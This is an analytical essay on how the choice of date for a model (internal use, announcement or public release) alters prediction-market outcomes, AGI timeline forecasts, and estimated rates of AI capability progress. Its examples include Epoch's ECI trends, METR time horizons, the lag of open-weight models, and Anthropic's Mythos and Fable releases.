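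The rules of an older bet separate capability from release more explicitly. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Christiano at no more than 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. An existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to publish the AI's code before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real capability.

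The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* followed Yudkowsky's view. The AI had to be built before the olympiad but did not have to be released. The experimental models that OpenAI and Google used to reach gold-medal scores in 2025 met that rule, but neither would have qualified for the Grand Challenge.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts forecast the longest AI time horizon, at an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. This result nearly matched the experts' forecast almost eight months before the end of the year.

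The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If a company built such a system and kept it for its own research, the advance could count immediately towards the survey's question about time horizons, but it would not count towards the AGI question until the company sold the system.

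### One release, two answers

Prediction markets had offered several bets on what became Anthropic's release of 9 June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. The bets resolved in opposite ways because their rules differed.

According to Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026), the American prediction market Kalshi required Anthropic to release "a model called Mythos" to the public outside a closed beta, even if only through an expensive subscription. Polymarket, a competitor, also required public access but counted any model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026). Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) accepted general public use, API access or a listing in a major cloud catalogue.

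| Market | What had to become available | Did Fable 5 count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, before 15 June | A model called Mythos | No, because of its name | No |
| Polymarket, by 9 June | A model named Mythos or described as Mythos-class | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold, by 17 June | A model named Claude Fable | Yes | Yes |

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket could have agreed about what Anthropic would do and still have been right to bet in opposite directions, because the markets' terms differed. News reports did not make that difference clear. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) correctly described Fable 5 as a Mythos-tier model for general release, which a casual reader could easily have taken as a win on Kalshi.

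Kalshi's later deadlines of 1 July, 1 August and 1 September also passed without a public model called Mythos. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* had shown a 90% chance of one before 2027, but the last trade on 12 August was at 17 cents, or about 17%. Fable 5 was already on sale by then, so anyone who read the price as the chance of public access to this class of model would have wrongly concluded that access had become less likely.

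Traders in a different Kalshi market bet on the next release in Anthropic's Mythos tier, and a release under the name Fable counted. The market paid out on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

How a rule treats waitlists can matter even more than how it treats names. Polymarket's rule counts a model as released once anyone can join a waitlist for it, which puts the release of GPT-3 525 days earlier than a rule that excludes waitlists.

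Some forecasting questions depend on a model's performance rather than its name. Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* asks when a model that Americans can use without a waitlist will match Mythos Preview on at least three of five programming benchmarks. This is close to a forecast of the capability lag.

In April 2026 the market's central estimate was 25 July, and June was the most likely month, at 32%. By May the estimate had moved to 4 September, and the probability of June had fallen to 20%. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic's plan not to release Mythos Preview may have led traders to expect too long a wait for a comparable model. But the market also required benchmark scores from official leaderboards, and some traders may have been allowing for delays in those scores.

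### AGI timelines in 2025

An AGI timeline is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence will exist. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, short timelines spread through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI presented o1 and o3. In the second half of 2025, timelines lengthened again. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system had moved from mid-2031 to 2033 by the end of the year.

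People may have shortened their timelines because of scores that no product could match, then lengthened them once they used the released o3. The share of the swing this could explain depends on how they forecast. If someone in January 2025 expected AGI in six years, and their only mistake was treating o3 as available 117 days too early, correcting it would add about four months to their forecast.

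The correction would be larger if forecasters had extrapolated the pace from o1 to o3. OpenAI announced the two models 99 days apart but released the full versions 132 days apart. At the slower pace, a six-year forecast becomes eight years, a change about as large as the one on Metaculus. But few careful forecasters would rely on one pair of models.

The gap between o3's announcement and release does not explain the timing of the swing well. Outside testers published the released o3's lower scores in April 2025, months before 80,000 Hours says the mood changed. Benchmark results also largely kept up with forecasts. Of the five medians in AI Digest's survey, only the one for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes that year's progress on the length of software tasks as on trend or somewhat above it.

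A better explanation is that people found the models less useful than their scores had suggested. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines had. Revenue is evidence against this explanation. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the products useful enough to pay for, even as many commentators grew more sceptical.

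The gap was therefore probably a minor cause of the longer timelines. The o3 announcement had helped shorten them earlier, but so had o1, which subscribers could use. Nobody has published data that separate the two effects.

Forecasters shortened their timelines again in early 2026, this time pointing to generally available models. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5.

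Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI's effect on their coding speed had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. A later forecast update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), calculates that the gain was doubling about every two months. It then lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos, a restricted model, was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is sensible because the forecasters accepted that the jump was real without assuming that every later model would bring another.

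### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. They kept the limits on cost and unfair advantages, and still did not require a release. The rules also let Lifland, who settles the questions, count a model that a company releases in 2026 but testers evaluate after the year ends.

One question that does depend on release dates is Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which uses a line fitted through the models that set a record when they were released. Mythos Preview has a measured time horizon but no public release date, so Lifland may have to decide what date to give it, or whether to include it.

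The organisers will settle the questions after the end of the year. In April, the Manifold market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave its highest probability, 28%, to a score between 170 and 175. The best score so far is 173.

Forecasts for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, were much too low. In February, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, and models have since reached 100%. Faults in the test explain some of that error. Before Epoch AI addressed them in June, the highest achievable score may have been well below 90%.

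Forecasts of long time horizons are harder to settle. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, describes a forecast, made a month earlier, that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which the author soon thought too low. The longest measured horizon is still well below 24 hours, but the forecast could look too high simply because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure the best models.

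## How the choice of date changes estimates of AI progress

Forecasts of AI capability often start from a trend line, which requires a score and a date for each model. Progress can look faster or slower depending on whether models are dated by internal use, announcement or general availability.

The simplest estimate compares two models:

rate of progress = gain in score ÷ time between the two models' dates

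The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to calculate a rate of progress because its scale is linear. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Switching from announcement dates to release dates changes the time between two models by the difference between their gaps from announcement to release. The estimated rate stays the same if both models had the same gap and falls if the later model had a longer one.

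### The jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On Anthropic's graph, Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Claude Mythos Preview about 161 (both read by eye).

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The comparable public model, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June. The same 8-point gain therefore gives very different rates:

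| Date used for the newer model | Days after Opus 4.6's release | Points a year | Multiple of the earlier trend, about 16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of internal use, about a month before the announcement | About 30 | About 97 | 6 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 61 | About 48 | 3 |
| Release of Fable 5 | 124 | About 24 | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which is likely for most tasks. If Fable 5 was more capable, the true rate by release date was somewhat above 24.

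The first row is misleading because it compares one model's internal use with another's release. Anthropic's staff presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release too. If they had it for a month, the interval is 61 days again and the rate is 48.

A similar objection applies to the 48-point figure, which compares a preview with a finished release. Anthropic might have been able to show Opus 4.6 to selected partners well before February. If it could have done so a month earlier, the interval would be 91 days and the rate about 32 points a year.

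Anthropic published its own estimates of the speed-up, using the announcement date. It fitted one trend up to a chosen model and another after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on one new model and two months. It implies a gain of about 11 points in those months, but the graph shows about 8, so the fitting method or reading the graph by eye must account for some of the difference. Using Fable 5's release date would reduce the two estimates to roughly 1.3 and 2.1 times.

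On 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic compared both models with a trend line through its earlier record-setting models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. By 9 June the line had risen by another 2.3 points, so a model with Mythos Preview's score would then have been only about three months ahead.

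Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration. It came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development, and it was not Anthropic's best model. But someone who followed only generally available models would have seen Anthropic's progress continue at its usual pace in April and then jump in June.

### Longer trends

Very short intervals can give absurd annual rates. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic gained 1 point in the 70 days between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, a rate of 5 points a year. It then gained almost 5 points in the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a rate of about 145 points a year.

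Epoch AI avoids this problem by fitting a line to the models that had the highest score when they were released. In its data from 1 September 2026, the line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI dates models by release, so the full o1 appears in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. The data does not include Mythos Preview.

The same calculation with other dates gives these results:

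| Dates used | Points a year since September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's release dates | 14.2 |
| Fable 5's score moved to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 14.3 |
| The same change, with o1 and o3 also moved to their announcements | About 11 |

Moving only the newest model to its announcement date hardly changes a trend line based on 21 months of data. Moving o1 and o3 as well makes progress look slower, the opposite of the effect of moving Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced o1 and o3 about three to four months before their full release, so using announcement dates shifts their high scores towards the start of the line, and less of the progress falls in the later months.

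The figure of 11 is rough because it is based on the released models' scores, and the o3 that was announced was a different model from the one released. But even 11 points a year is almost twice the earlier rate. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. One of the three was the ECI, where progress accelerated whether models are dated by announcement or by release.

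The trend also provides a second check on Mythos Preview. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not published an official score for the model, but that outsiders placed it on the trend. Fable 5's score of 162.5, half a point above Epoch AI's line on the day of its release, supports their estimate. A model with that score on 7 April would have been 3 points above the line, or about two and a half months ahead, but still within the range Epoch AI would expect for the next record.

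Anthropic's index suggested a much larger break. Todd's best guess was that this index gives more weight to programming and to tasks that a model does independently, while progress in mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, whereas Epoch AI's line uses the record holder from any company. In February, Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below that line, so part of Anthropic's jump was catching up with OpenAI.

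### Which models METR measures

The trend in METR's time horizon also depends on which date is used for each model, and on which models METR includes. METR normally waits until a model is public, but on 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Mythos Preview, a month before the public could use any comparable model. So in practice, METR could treat a model as public once its developer had announced it.

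The same page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result. At that point, METR's chart included a model that most people could not use but lacked several that they could. METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity, so a model missing from the chart may be just as capable as those on it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it has the same omissions and cannot serve as an independent check.

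METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows how quickly time horizons would be doubling if the early Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same horizon:

| Mythos Preview's time horizon | Doubling time by announcement date | Doubling time by Fable 5's release date |
|---|---|---|
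| 8.5 hours | No growth | No growth |
| 16 hours | About 5 months | About 10 months |
| 55 hours | About 4 weeks | About 8 weeks |

Changing the date doubles the estimated doubling time, but the uncertainty in METR's measurement matters far more. The interval ranges from a decline to a doubling every month.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in its previous study.

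For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. If the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

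Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. It included only models with enough public benchmark results. The study's data table labels some systems as unreleased and lists a model's publication date separately from the release date of a particular version. For o3, the two dates are those of its announcement and release, so researchers could repeat the analysis with announcement dates.

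Adding Mythos Preview from 7 April would not have changed the four-month lag. The lag depends on when closed models passed the level that open-weight models have now reached, and no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview that spring. The difference in score would have increased immediately, but its average over the period would have risen by only about half a point, because Mythos Preview would have held the record for just the last 52 days and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came within a point of Fable 5's score on 23 April.

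The choice of date would also change the lag itself once open-weight models caught up. If one reached a score of 162, just below Fable 5's, four months after Fable 5's release, its lag would be about six months when counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which came 63 days before that release.

If companies typically use their closed models internally for a month before release, dating those models from the start of internal use would increase the estimated lag of open-weight models behind them from four months to five. But developers of open-weight models also use them before release, so a fair comparison would move their dates too. If both groups waited equally long, the lag would still be four months.

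More recent open-weight models have not clearly closed the gap. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged it capable of many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. Its ECI score of 157.3 was higher than that of any model released before GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days before Kimi K3. By the rule that requires a higher estimated score, Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days behind when it was released. The average lag is longer because it also includes the days spent waiting for the next open-weight model.

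The lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the skill being measured. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity and a September estimate of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers restrict their models most in cybersecurity, so whether restricted models are counted probably affects the estimate more there than for general ability.

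### The trend in late 2026

Progress on Epoch AI's public index has recently been faster than its September trend line. Extended to 3 December 2026, the line reaches 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0. The best score is now 173, which is about 4 points, or three and a half months, ahead of the line. This comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates all scores as it adds results. For example, o1's score has fallen from 142.7 in the September data to 141.

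METR has since measured progress at Anthropic using models unavailable to the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August to October with access to internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

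METR's estimate was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Globaia notes. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR said this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

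Unreleased models can reveal an acceleration months before the public notices it, but including them makes it easy to mix dates. Suppose an analyst dates older models by release and the newest by internal testing, two months before it goes on sale, and finds a year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate. If the newest model were also dated by release, the same progress would have taken 14 months, and the speed-up would be only about 1.6 times.

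Such differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one condition is that capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power or other resources. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it.

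METR concluded that the rate had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That lead is not much longer than the 63 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and Fable 5's release, so the comparison needs to use announcement dates for both or release dates for both. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.
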